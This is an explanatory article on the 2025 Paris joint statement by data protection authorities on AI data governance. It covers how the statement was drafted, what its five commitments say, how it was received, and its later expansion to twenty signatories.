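# The 2025 Paris joint statement of data protection authorities on AI data governance

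## Who signed the statement in Paris, and how did it come about?

On 11 February 2025, the data protection authorities of Korea, France, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Australia signed a joint statement on artificial intelligence and the personal data used in it. They signed it in Paris at a side event to the AI Action Summit, an international meeting that France hosted that week. The signatories were Haksoo Ko, chairperson of Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC); Marie-Laure Denis, president of France's Commission Nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés (CNIL); John Edwards, head of the British Information Commissioner's Office (ICO); Dale Sunderland of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC); and Carly Kind, Privacy Commissioner at the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC).

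*Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (2025), available on the CNIL's website, has nine short numbered paragraphs, and the last five are commitments. "Data governance" means the rules, roles and safeguards by which an organisation or a state controls how data is collected, used and shared. Italy's authority, the Garante, joined the first signatories later, in September 2025 in Seoul, where the number of signatories reached twenty, according to the CNIL.

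### Data protection authorities and their interest in AI

A data protection authority is an independent public body that supervises how organisations use personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. It can investigate and order changes, though its powers and the law it applies differ from country to country. France and Ireland apply the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, and Korea and Australia have their own privacy acts.

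Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a lawful ground to use personal data. These grounds include the person's consent and the need to perform a contract with that person. An organisation may also rely on a legitimate interest without consent, but the interest must be real, the use must be necessary to serve it, and the interest must be weighed against the rights of the people concerned.

AI developers encounter these rules early, when they train large models on huge collections of text and images, often copied from the web. These collections contain the names, photographs and remarks of people who have no dealings with the developer and cannot easily be asked for consent. A model may also memorise some of its training data, and the CNIL advises in *AI and GDPR* that the developer must inform the people concerned where this can happen. Once the model is in use, people type in more personal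 data about themselves and others.

In their *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024), the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities wrote that AI systems can also harm people less directly, by exposing them to unfair stereotyping and discrimination even without processing their data. They also repeated a 2023 position that existing privacy law applies to generative AI. In 2025 the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of privacy authorities, went into more detail, resolving that data protection principles cover the use of personal data to train and fine-tune models, as the Future of Privacy Forum reported in *GPA 2025 AI development and human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). Developers still need to know which lawful ground to use, and the five authorities put that problem first among their commitments in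 Paris.

### A Korean draft

A few days before the event, the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily reported in *PIPC Hosts Side Event at AI Summit* that the PIPC had drafted the declaration and that the text was final. The newspaper traced the declaration's content to a policy the PIPC had announced in August 2023, which combined principle-based regulation with a risk-based approach. Under principle-based regulation, the law sets general standards and leaves flexibility in how to meet them. A risk-based approach makes safeguards stricter where the likely harm is greater.

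The 2023 policy was a response to the confusion that followed ChatGPT, when Korean companies feared falling behind and did not know what data they could use. Asia Business Daily's *Eliminating Personal Data Infringement While Preserving the AI Ecosystem* describes the guidance the PIPC gave them on 3 August 2023. The commission gathered its past interpretations and decisions under the Personal Information Protection Act and arranged them by stage, from planning through data collection and training to the finished service. For the planning stage, it called for privacy by design, which means building safeguards into a system from the start. For data collection, it distinguished general personal information, publicly available information, video and biometric data, and it set out when developers of large language models may use publicly available information.

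The rest of the policy covered how the regulator would deal with companies. A new AI privacy team would answer their legal questions case by case. Under a "preliminary adequacy review", a company could ask the PIPC to examine a planned service, and the two would work out how it could comply, in principle within 60 days. If the PIPC then found the company's implementation adequate, it would impose no administrative sanctions. The commission also planned to have a model for assessing AI risks ready by 2025 and to test it through regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, with advice or limited relief from the rules. Ko said at the time that practical efforts to minimise infringements mattered more than "unconditional 'zero risk'".

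Much of this reappears in the Paris text, including privacy by design, sandboxes, proportionate safety measures and the aim of reducing legal uncertainty. The PIPC had also planned from the beginning to work with foreign authorities on common norms, which was part of its 2023 policy, and it was already due to host the Global Privacy Assembly in 2025. Ko called the Paris event proof that Korea could lead internationally on privacy, so the commission had a reason to stress its own part. The CNIL, in *Data governance and AI* (2025), and the Data Protection Commission, in *Data protection authorities sign joint declaration on AI* (2025), announced the signing without naming a drafter, and it is unclear how much the other four authorities changed the Korean text.

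Poland's authority, UODO, gave a different account of the statement's origin when it signed in September. *The President of the PL SA signed a statement on data management* (2025) places the drafting at the Paris summit, which the dates make unlikely. By 6 February the CNIL had announced, in *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), that the authorities at the event would sign a joint declaration on the 11th, and the Korean press was describing a finished document. The Polish wording is probably a loose way of saying that the statement came out of the summit.

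The PIPC had already been working with the French authority, the CNIL. The two signed a cooperation agreement in October 2022, and on 27 September 2024 they held their third meeting on AI policy, in Paris. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Statement on PIPC and CNIL Cooperation on AI Policy*, they discussed the risk assessment model that the PIPC was still developing and the CNIL's July 2024 advice on deploying generative AI.

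They also worked together in the Global Privacy Assembly, where they chaired the working group on AI with the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority for the EU's institutions. The Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a survey by the CNIL and the PIPC of the group's members about their work on generative AI. Sixteen replied, and only a small number had done anything specific to generative AI. The group had wanted more contributors for the survey report, but its members lacked the resources.

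The working group met again on 4 February 2025, one week before the signing. Its report for that year, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers human oversight, auditing, insurance and employment but does not mention the Paris statement. The statement seems to have grown out of the Korean-French partnership and reached the wider association only later.

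The G7 authorities' statement of 11 October 2024 was also a forerunner in some of its themes. The G7 regulators wanted data protection principles in the design of AI systems, cited their experience with sandboxes and favoured cooperation with competition and consumer authorities. But only two of the five Paris signatories, the CNIL and the ICO, belong to the G7 group. Korea's PIPC (2026) dates its first invitation to a G7 roundtable to 2025. The two texts also have different audiences. In 2024 the regulators were writing largely for governments, which they asked for a role in the new AI institutions and enough money and staff to carry it out. They did not discuss which lawful ground developers can rely on for training or the legal certainty that businesses were asking for, both of which are central to the Paris text. The PIPC had been working on these issues since 2023.

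### The roundtables of 11 February

The authorities signed the statement at an event held by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body through which mostly wealthy countries coordinate economic policy. The OECD organised two roundtables with the PIPC and the CNIL. It wanted privacy regulation to count as "a strategic cornerstone for the governance of trustworthy AI", which was not guaranteed at a summit largely about investment and growth.

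The OECD ran the first roundtable, on access to data and data sharing, where Singapore and Estonia were to present their national data strategies. The roundtable had nearly the same title as a policy brief that the OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) had listed for 6 February. The PIPC and the CNIL hosted the second, on "trustworthy and accountable data governance", with the British, Irish and Australian authorities as guests. Kate Colleary, who leads the Irish branch of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attended both. Her *Notes from the IAPP Europe* is the fullest description of what the regulators said.

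The Korean officials presented their sandbox through a case in which developers had used recordings of real victims' voices to build AI models to counter phishing. Such recordings are highly sensitive, and a company acting alone might well have hesitated to use them. The CNIL focused on the difficulties of web scraping, the automated copying of web pages: limiting the data to what is needed, collecting it lawfully and telling people about the collection. It also had its own sandbox and guidance on building datasets.

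Ireland's DPC took a firmer tone. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the DPC their lead regulator under the GDPR. Its officials described an "open door" for companies that come before they launch a product, but they also recalled making companies pause deployments. In one case, from the previous July, the DPC had gone to the High Court to stop an organisation from processing data. In another, an organisation had not introduced the transparency and opt-out measures it had itself identified as necessary. The DPC had also sent questions to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, and the board had answered in December 2024 with an opinion on personal data in AI models.

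The ICO said that its guidance accepts legitimate interest as a lawful basis for training AI models, though developers must still specify their purpose and show that the use is necessary. The OAIC's representatives said that Australia had no AI-specific legislation but that existing law applied to AI. They pointed to two recent guides, one on using commercial AI products and the other on scraping publicly available personal information.

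Colleary also lists participants from the EDPB, Estonia, Germany, Japan, Singapore and Slovenia, none of whom signed that day. The five signatories were the two hosts of the second roundtable and their three invited guests. The list is probably short for that reason rather than because anyone objected to the text.

Afterwards, the Korean press and Colleary emphasized different things. According to Asia Business Daily's *Five Countries Including Korea, England, and France Take Steps*, the participants agreed that uncertainty, not regulation itself, was the biggest obstacle to AI innovation, and they recommended addressing it with sandboxes and a principle-based approach. Colleary also heard about uncertainty, but she said the regulators wanted both practical guidance and a readiness to enforce. Given the Irish court case, her account is more complete.

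### Legal standing, and the summit's other declaration

Regulators, not governments, signed the statement. It is not a treaty and creates no legal duties, so a company that trains a model in France has the same obligations under the GDPR as before. The signatories also made few commitments that outsiders could hold them to. They "commit" to foster a shared understanding and exchange information, and they will draw on outside expertise "when possible", but they set no deadline and appointed nobody to check progress. The statement's value is in showing how regulators intend to use the discretion their laws already give them.

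Governments issued their own declaration that day at the AI Action Summit, held on 10 and 11 February. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the summit followed meetings at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. The summit was far larger than the OECD roundtables. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that it drew over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, and that 61 countries and regional blocs backed the final declaration.

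That declaration, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces in full, covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and sustainable development. It refers to human rights, consumer protection and intellectual property, but does not contain the words "privacy" or "data protection". The only common position on personal data at the summit was in the regulators' text.

France, Ireland, Korea and Australia signed the main declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, as Hallam reported for the broadcaster DW in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against "excessive regulation" and blamed the GDPR and other EU rules for compliance costs that smaller companies could not afford. His view was nearly the opposite of the one the Korean press reported from the OECD roundtables on the same day.

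The British government had other reasons. A spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. Edwards still signed the regulators' statement. This did not contradict the government's position, because the ICO is independent and the statement does not deal with national security or new international institutions. His signature committed only his own office and did not change British policy on AI.

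## What does the statement commit the authorities to?

The authorities explain in the first four paragraphs of the statement why they think AI needs better data governance, and then make their commitments.

### The diagnosis in paragraphs 1 to 4

The authorities begin with AI's "immense opportunities" for science, the economy and society, then turn to its risks. Besides threats to privacy and other fundamental rights, they list discrimination, misinformation and hallucination, in which an AI system presents false statements as true. They write that these are "often caused by the inappropriate processing of data".

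This is partly right. If a company trains a recruitment model on records from years in which managers passed over women, the model will tend to pass over women too. A language model trained on outdated or false web pages will repeat some of their errors. An organisation can also give a sound model the wrong file about a person. Data protection law already covers some of these cases because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Colleary reported that the ICO raised accuracy at the Paris roundtable.

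There are other causes, and for hallucination they are probably more important. A language model learns to predict likely text, which is not always true. If asked for the birthday of an obscure person, it may give a plausible but wrong date even if every page in its training data was accurate and lawfully collected. Developers can make this worse by scoring models on tests that give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know". Misinformation often comes from people who use a properly working model to deceive others. Discrimination can come from the choice of what to predict. A hospital that uses past spending to measure medical need will underestimate the needs of patients who could not afford care, even if every figure in its records is correct.

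The authorities do not define "inappropriate", and the strength of their claim depends on its meaning. If it covers every poor decision about data, the claim is hard to dispute but has almost no content. The claim is too strong if the word means processing that breaks data protection law, since a developer can obey the law and still produce a model that hallucinates. The wording does suit regulators whose powers concern data. A company that followed all their advice would still need other remedies for false answers, such as different training methods or checks on the model's output.

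In paragraph 2, the authorities say that organisations should follow privacy rules "and other norms", practise privacy by design from the planning stage, and keep technical and procedural safeguards in place for as long as the system exists. They give no examples, but the CNIL's guidance shows what one of them had in mind. According to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), the CNIL completed a set of 13 practical guides on developing AI systems in 2025, with a checklist that covers topics from the system's purpose and data minimisation to security and people's rights.

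In paragraph 3, the authorities give five reasons why data processing in AI has become so complex. AI is used in many sectors, including health, policing, recruitment and education. It involves a long chain of participants around the world, including the people who assemble and label datasets, the companies that host models, and end users. It needs vast amounts of data, the processing is hard to control and make transparent, and the technology changes very quickly.

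The long chain may be the hardest of these for a regulator. If a developer releases an open-source model that has memorised someone's personal data, and others build new models from it, a request to delete the data from the first model does not remove it from the later ones. In December 2025 the CNIL released an experimental tool for tracing which models were built from which, so that people could exercise their rights over the later models too.

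In paragraph 4, the authorities write that citizens and businesses need legal certainty, but that the rules should also be flexible enough for different kinds of innovation. These demands are in tension because a more precise rule gives companies more certainty but may be less suited to new technology. The authorities' answer is to help companies comply. Individual advice can give one company certainty without setting a rule for everyone, but it helps other companies only if the regulator publishes what it decided.

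### Lawful grounds for training (paragraph 5)

The first commitment is "to foster our shared understanding of lawful grounds" for using data in AI training "in our respective jurisdictions". The last phrase means that each authority keeps its own law, so the five undertake only to understand one another's positions, not to agree. They add that clear standards "should be developed", without saying by whom.

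The statement lists consent, contractual necessity and legitimate interest as examples of legal grounds, in no order of preference. It names four factors to consider: the specific purpose of the development, the kind of data it requires, what the people concerned would reasonably expect, and what the developer does to reduce the risks. European regulators consider much the same factors when they examine a claim of legitimate interest, so this paragraph of the statement fits legitimate interest better than consent.

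On its website, the CNIL summarised this commitment as a promise to "clarify legal bases for the processing of data by AI". That is firmer than what the five authorities signed, because a regulator can foster understanding without taking a position on a legal basis, but can't clarify one that way. It is also broader, because the commitment covers only training, not everything a company does with a finished model.

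To seriously honor the commitment to a shared understanding, each authority would have to publish its interpretation of the different grounds and explain to the others where and why it disagrees with theirs. Outsiders can check what the authorities publish but can hardly check whether they understand each other, because two regulators may understand each other perfectly and still disagree. An authority would clearly break the commitment only if it stayed silent on the subject for years.

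### Safety measures based on evidence (paragraph 6)

The authorities also promise to exchange information and reach a shared understanding of "proportionate safety measures". These measures should be based on rigorous scientific assessments and suited to each use. For example, a model trained on patient records would need stronger protection than a spelling checker.

A regulator needs test results to make such judgements. This became urgent in the EU with the EDPB's opinion of December 2024, which said that the GDPR applies in many cases to models themselves because they can memorise personal data. A developer therefore has to examine a model to know whether it falls under the GDPR. In June 2025 the CNIL began the PANAME project to build a software library for this purpose, together with France's cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and a state centre of expertise on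 digital regulation. In its annual report published in 2026, the CNIL still described the library as forthcoming.

PANAME's partners are all French, so the project produces evidence but does not by itself share it with Korea or Australia. The authorities have exchanged information mostly in older forums. On 30 June 2026, the PIPC (2026) held a webinar for two working groups of the Global Privacy Assembly, where officials from Korea, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Croatia and Ghana described their AI policies. The PIPC presented its risk management model, its guidelines on generative AI and a sandbox case, and planned a second session on AI investigations for later in the year. Only two of the five Paris signatories gave presentations, and the talks covered policy and practical experience, which is still some way from a common view of which safeguards work.

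The authorities also wrote that the relevance of the measures should be "regularly updated". The statement does not call for a joint list of measures with the evidence for each and the date of its last review, which would let an outsider judge whether this is being done.

### Monitoring AI's effects (paragraph 7)

The authorities commit to "continuously monitor" the technical and social implications of AI and to draw on the knowledge of NGOs, universities, businesses and other public bodies "when possible". This is the easiest of the five commitments to keep, because any authority with a few technologists on its staff monitors AI in some sense, and an authority that consults nobody can say that consultation was not possible.

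British regulators provide an example of a more serious effort. In Paris the ICO stressed its work in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a non-statutory body where it meets the competition authority (CMA), the communications regulator (Ofcom) and the Financial Conduct Authority. For the DRCF's *2025/26 Workplan* (2025), the four regulators asked outsiders what they should study and received 47 responses, 51% from industry and 41% from civil society and academia. They then chose agentic AI (systems that carry out complex tasks autonomously) as one of three subjects for "horizon scanning" and promised to publish something on it in 2026.

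The DRCF regulators published their promised joint paper on the future of agentic AI on 31 March 2026. PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here* notes that the paper sets no policy and is meant to speed up informed debate. The DRCF (2026) added research on consumers' attitudes to AI risks to its next plan, along with a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks. The forum had announced the paper's subject and year in advance, so anyone could check whether it delivered, but paragraph 7 of the Paris statement contains nothing comparable.

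### Legal certainty and sandboxes (paragraph 8)

The fourth commitment is to reduce legal uncertainty and "secure space for innovation" where data processing is essential to AI. This "may include" regulatory sandboxes and tools for sharing good practice, so the commitment does not require an authority to have a sandbox. Any measures the authorities use should be consistent with privacy principles. The Korean and French sandboxes differ so much that they are almost two different things.

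Korea's sandbox can exempt a company from certain rules for a limited time. Accounts of the Korean anti-phishing projects suggest that Colleary's description of the material in the PIPC's Paris example, "real victim voice data", is too simple. In one project, the National Forensic Service planned to turn about 21,000 calls into text and remove sensitive details before giving them to the phone company SK Telecom, according to Asia Business Daily's *Breakthrough in Using Call Data for Developing AI to Prevent Voice Phishing*. In another, the phone company KT built a service that compares a caller's voice with the voices of known fraudsters. Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025) states that the forensic service supplied recordings of the criminals. KT's system learns to recognise the criminals' voices, though the victims' voices may well have been on the original calls.

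Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition* reports that KT launched this service on 30 July 2025 after developing it in a sandbox with the PIPC, the science ministry and the forensic service. The forensic service spent about ten months refining the recordings. KT said its phishing detection was 91.6% accurate over 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025 and prevented about 71 billion won in losses. Those calls came before the new voice recognition was launched, so the figures cannot measure what the sandbox added. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* records that on 9 July 2025 the PIPC also approved such a service, proposed by KT and its competitor LG Uplus, through its preliminary adequacy review.

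Sandbox approvals are exceptions that last two to four years, but on 20 August 2026 Korea's parliament passed an amendment that gives this kind of data use a permanent legal basis. It allows a company to reuse lawfully collected personal data to develop AI if the PIPC approves. The PIPC's English announcement, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), gives two alternative conditions. A project can qualify if anonymised or pseudonymised data would not suffice, or if the development is in the public interest. The law firm BKL's article-by-article account, *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), lists three conditions, all of which a company must meet. Anonymised or pseudonymised data must make development difficult, the company must have strong safeguards, and the project must serve the public, society or the people concerned with a manifestly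 low risk of unjustified harm. BKL's account is more reliable, since the announcement is an unofficial translation.

The PIPC must decide in each case which rules to lift, and must publish the applicant's name and a summary of any risk assessment. Publishing these details should help later applicants, who can also get a simpler review if their project resembles an approved one. The amendment takes effect on 9 March 2027. A draft decree of 23 November 2026 would require companies to appoint a responsible person and destroy the data once they no longer need it, as 박 reported in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야* (2026).

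Companies apply to join a sandbox, but the people whose data they use do not. 권 (2026), a Korean patent attorney, raises this difficulty in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, and the Paris text does not address it. In May 2026 the science ministry allowed a trauma care project to film patients in resuscitation rooms, many of them unconscious, and to ask for their consent afterwards. In July another phishing detector received an exemption, and the people on the other end of the calls had not applied either. 권 accepts that these projects serve the public, but argues that the limits on access and storage and the rules for stopping a trial then need testing as much as the technology does, and that a sandbox succeeds only if its results are used in laws and guidance. By that standard the phishing cases did well, since the new law grew out of the same problem.

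The French sandbox gives participants advice but no exemption from the GDPR. The CNIL chooses a theme, selects a few projects and works with them for several months. The third edition covered AI in public services, and its participants were the employment agency France Travail, the Nantes metropolitan authority and the Paris transport operator RATP. For six months CNIL staff helped them with questions such as how to build a training dataset and when human intervention in a decision is meaningful. In April 2025 the CNIL published the lessons for everyone else (*Artificial intelligence and public services*, 2025). The next edition covered services for the elderly, and in its 2026 annual report the CNIL still presents the public-service projects as its results on AI.

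The French model more easily meets the requirement to be consistent with privacy principles, because nobody loses a protection under it. But it cannot help a company whose project the law forbids. Paragraph 8 allows both models, and outsiders can count sandboxes, guides and published decisions under either. It is harder to tell whether uncertainty has fallen, because nobody measured it at the start.

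### Work with other regulators (paragraph 9)

Finally, the authorities promise to work more closely with regulators of competition, consumer protection and intellectual property, so that different laws on AI fit together. A competition authority, for example, may want a dominant company to share its data with rivals, while a privacy authority may not want that data shared.

The DRCF was set up for this purpose in July 2020, long before the statement. It ran a pilot in which companies could ask all four regulators at once about an AI product and receive free, informal advice. The pilot ended in February 2025, the month of the Paris signing, after helping 17 organisations, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In March 2025 the CMA and the ICO published a text on how data protection, competition and consumer law interact for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other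 products build. The DRCF has since opened a successor to the pilot, a "thematic innovation hub", with agentic AI as its first theme.

Even this well-developed forum covers only part of paragraph 9. The CMA deals with both competition and consumer protection, but no intellectual property authority belongs to the DRCF, although copyright is one of the main disputes over training data. The DRCF also set itself a more specific task than the five authorities did in Paris, which was to "identify and resolve any points of conflict" between its members' rules on AI. An authority can strengthen its "interactions" by holding a few more meetings, and outsiders would notice a failure only when two regulators gave a company contradictory orders.

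### What the text leaves out

The statement uses the word "proportionate" once, for the safety measures in paragraph 6. The authorities do not promise proportionate fines or investigations, and the words "investigation" and "enforcement" do not appear. Coordination in the statement means sharing information and understanding. If the Korean and French authorities suspected the same developer of the same offence, the statement would not oblige them to pool their evidence or divide the work. The GDPR gives EU authorities a procedure for cross-border cases, which Colleary heard regulators praise in Paris, but the statement creates no equivalent for Korea, Australia or the United Kingdom. It also creates no secretariat, no reporting duty and no penalty for a signatory that does nothing.

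The statement names no company, model or type of AI, so it applies as well to the agents of 2026 as it did to the chatbots of 2025. A more serious omission is that it does not explain how people can find out whether a developer has used their data, object to that use or have the data deleted. It refers only generally to rights and to people's reasonable expectations. The CNIL published recommendations on these rights in the month of the signing, but the five authorities made no joint commitment on them.

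## How was the statement received, and how did five signatories become twenty?

The first notices appeared within a day or so, and most only summarised the statement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced it in two sentences with a link to the text. The Law Society Gazette's *DPC signs Paris declaration on AI data* (2025), written for Irish solicitors, quotes several passages and adds that the European Commission had issued guidelines a week earlier on which software counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. The law firm Hunton listed the five commitments for its clients and highlighted, without comment, the authorities' claim to a "leading role" in shaping data governance.

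Korean readers got a firmer version of the statement. Asia Business Daily's *Five Countries Including Korea, England, and France Take Steps* lists "establishing clear legal grounds" and "operating regulatory sandboxes" among the declaration's main points, though the authorities had committed to neither. The newspaper was passing on an announcement by the PIPC, which drafted the statement.

### A law firm's view of the regulators' motives

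In a blog post from the month of the signing, *DP regulators focus on AI innovation and collaboration*, the London law firm Slaughter and May found it encouraging, "particularly for global businesses", that regulators wanted to work together across borders. It also took the British signature as a sign that the ICO hoped to lead on these issues internationally. The firm's enthusiasm is easy to understand, since a company that sells one model in five countries would much rather deal with one interpretation of the law than with five, but the authorities had promised only to understand each other's interpretations.

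Slaughter and May did not expect regulators to be lenient on AI, and thought more enforcement might follow in the coming months. It noted that the EDPB had just widened its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement generally and was preparing a "quick response" team to coordinate national authorities. Several of those authorities were already examining the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and Italy's had ordered it blocked.

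It also suggested that the statement's tone was friendly because the authorities wanted to avoid "being seen as AI blockers" by their governments and other agencies, and because each may have hoped to become its country's lead AI regulator.

The first motive fits the text, in which the authorities offer to help companies "reconcile innovation with respect for individuals' rights" and leave out enforcement. The ICO had also recently issued its own pro-growth statement.

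The evidence for the second motive is mixed. The authorities write of their "leading role" in "shaping data governance", which is narrower than regulating AI. A privacy regulator can claim to lead on personal data without wanting to inspect medical devices or judge the safety of industrial robots. In paragraph 9, the authorities also accept that competition, consumer and intellectual property regulators have a part to play. Four months earlier, however, the G7 authorities, including the CNIL and the ICO, had openly asked governments for a role in the new AI institutions.

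The CNIL and the DPC had a particular reason to look useful, because the EU's AI Act lets each member state choose the bodies that enforce it. If the statement was a bid to lead that enforcement, it failed. In September 2025 the French and Irish governments announced plans to divide the work among many regulators. France proposed its consumer protection and fraud directorate, the DGCCRF, as coordinator, and Ireland planned a new national AI office for that job. The plans gave the CNIL and the DPC each a share of the work, though they may have wanted more.

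### Is uncertainty the main obstacle to innovation?

The Korean press reported that participants in the Paris roundtables saw uncertainty, rather than regulation itself, as the biggest obstacle to AI innovation. Ko likewise argued that new products, such as AI agents and services that run on a user's own device, make it harder everywhere to know what the rules require. He also wanted countries to make their different privacy rules work together.

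There is a good case for this view. A company that doesn't know whether it may use some data has to drop the project or risk being ordered to stop after it has paid to train a model. A large company can hire lawyers and absorb a fine, while a small one may give up. So a regulator could help innovation by explaining the law, without weakening anyone's protection.

Slaughter and May explain that, under CNIL guidance from the same week, a developer that cannot practically contact everyone whose data it has used may instead publish general information on its website, such as the categories of its sources. The CNIL also accepts that costs or practical constraints "may sometimes justify a refusal to exercise rights". Developers that feared having to write to millions of people now know that they probably need not. In settling that doubt, the CNIL chose an answer that favours developers and disadvantages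 people whose requests are refused.

A clear rule can also stop a project as surely as a vague one. Korea's sandbox is an example, because a company needs an exemption only when a rule prohibits what it plans to do. Explaining the old privacy act better would not have allowed what the 2026 amendment allows. Regulation was the obstacle in those cases, whether or not the old rule was a good one.

Regulators have also clarified the law in ways that reduce developers' uncertainty but add to their work. Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) quotes a resolution of the Global Privacy Assembly under which the public availability of personal data "does not automatically imply a lawful basis" for using it. The Assembly also asks developers to consider whether they can train a model without personal data, and to guard against attempts to extract such data from the finished model. Some companies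 may prefer a vague rule, since they can carry on until somebody settles its meaning.

The regulators' diagnosis also suits their powers. They can issue guidance but cannot repeal a statute, so uncertainty is the obstacle they are best able to remove. Asia Business Daily reports no figures from the roundtables that would show whether uncertainty or the statutes themselves are the greater obstacle. Uncertainty is probably a real obstacle, above all for small companies, but the claim that it is the biggest one rests on the impressions of roundtable participants.

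### The Seoul signing

Fifteen more authorities signed the statement on 17 September 2025, at a ceremony during the Global Privacy Assembly's annual conference in Seoul. CNIL's *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025) names all twenty signatories. The new signatories were the authorities of Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Croatia, Finland, Germany, Hong Kong, Italy, Luxembourg, Macao, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Spain and Sweden.

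According to Poland's UODO, the CNIL and the DPC had invited other authorities through the EDPB. This explains why 11 of the 15 newcomers come from the EU. With France and Ireland, the EU now has 13 of the 20 signatories. UODO does not explain how Canada, Hong Kong, Macao and New Zealand came to join.

The Assembly has over 140 members, so about one in seven signed. No authority from Africa, Latin America or the United States did. Of the five countries whose officials attended the Paris roundtables but did not initially sign, only Germany is now among the signatories.

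The new signatories accepted the Paris text unchanged. The copy for the Seoul signing ceremony, on the website of New Zealand's privacy commissioner, matches the February version word for word in all nine paragraphs and still has the February date. Hong Kong's authority later published a copy with the ceremony's date. The authorities avoided a negotiation among twenty regulators that might have taken years, but they also added nothing they had learned since February, even about the standards for training data that paragraph 5 calls for.

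Some reports count only nineteen signatories. TheLawyerMag's *NZ, 18 others sign joint statement on trustworthy data governance for AI*, which draws on a release from New Zealand's commissioner, leaves out the Netherlands, and so does UODO's notice. The mistake probably comes from the ceremony copy, which lists nineteen names, none of them Dutch.

The Netherlands is one of the twenty signatories, according to the official pages of both the CNIL and the Hong Kong privacy commissioner's office (PCPD, *Promote the Development of AI Deepen International Exchanges and Cooperation*, 2025). The Hong Kong office also published a photograph of its commissioner with representatives of the 19 other authorities. MLex's *Global AI data protection framework grows signatory numbers to 20* (2025) counts 15 new signatures, including the Dutch one. The Dutch authority may have confirmed too late for the organisers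 to add its name to the ceremony copy.

The new signatories described the statement differently. BfDI's *Global Privacy Assembly* (2025), the notice from Germany's federal authority, is headed "BfDI signs agreement to regulate AI," although the statement does not regulate anything. Michael Webster, New Zealand's commissioner, pointed out that most popular AI systems are developed outside his country. Good relations with foreign regulators are reason enough for a small regulator in that position to sign.

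Ada Chung, Hong Kong's commissioner, tied the signing to her government's policy of promoting AI development. Her summary omits only the first of the five commitments, which concerns lawful grounds for training. CADE, a project that helps civil society groups take part in digital policy, summarised the agreement without assessing it. Its notice, *Twenty data protection authorities commit to trustworthy data governance for AI*, includes the commitment on lawful grounds but uses the CNIL's stronger wording, a commitment to clarify legal bases.

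### Two other joint texts

In the same week, the Assembly adopted its resolution on the use of personal data to pre-train, train and fine-tune AI models. The OAIC proposed it with 15 co-sponsors. The members resolved to promote privacy principles among developers and international bodies, and to share what they learn about compliance and enforcement. They also promised to coordinate their enforcement on generative AI so that a "consistent standard" applies. The joint statement contains no such promise, but it recommends sandboxes, which the Future of Privacy Forum did not find in any of the Assembly's resolutions that year.

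The OAIC signed the statement and proposed the resolution, and the PCPD signed the statement and co-sponsored the resolution, so the regulators were not divided into a business-friendly camp and a strict one. They seem to have chosen their emphasis to suit the audience. They wrote the statement largely for governments and companies that worried about innovation, and the resolution for developers they might have to investigate. Slaughter and May had correctly expected both encouragement and enforcement from the same authorities.

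The Assembly was also more precise about human oversight. Canada's authority, which also signed the joint statement that week, proposed a resolution on what makes human oversight of an AI system's decisions "meaningful". Under the resolution, the person overseeing the system needs real control over the decision, suitable knowledge, enough resources and a chance to contest what the system proposes. The organisation should judge overseers by whether they did the checking, whatever the outcome of the decision. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications could compare its procedures with these criteria, while the joint statement has nothing similar.

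The PCPD reported that the members adopted both AI resolutions unanimously. The Future of Privacy Forum wrote "quasi-unanimously" because the public documents record one abstention from that year's resolutions, by the US Federal Trade Commission. Both accounts can be true if "unanimously" means only that nobody voted against the resolutions. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions* includes a third resolution from Seoul, on digital education.

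In February 2026 a much larger group of 61 authorities issued a joint statement on AI-generated imagery, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). They were responding to AI systems that produce realistic images and videos of identifiable people without their knowledge and consent, and were especially concerned about harm to children.

That is three times the number behind the data governance statement. A regulator can condemn such images without first deciding which lawful ground covers model training or how much room to give innovation. But a specific subject does not guarantee many signatories. The PCPD mentions an earlier joint statement on data scraping, a practice nearly as specific, that had only 16. It probably mattered more that fake images do obvious harm and that few governments would defend them. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how much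 regulators care about a subject, and the twenty from Seoul do not show that the other members of the Assembly objected to the text.

### Paris and Brussels in 2026

At the Seoul ceremony, the signatories had said they hoped more "like-minded" authorities would join. On 25 June 2026, the PIPC held a follow-up symposium in Paris on putting risk-based AI and data governance into practice, in partnership with the Korea Legislation Research Institute. The G7 privacy regulators were meeting in the city at the same time under the CNIL's presidency, with the PIPC as their guest. By then Kyung Hee Song had succeeded Ko, who had originally signed the statement, as the commission's chairperson.

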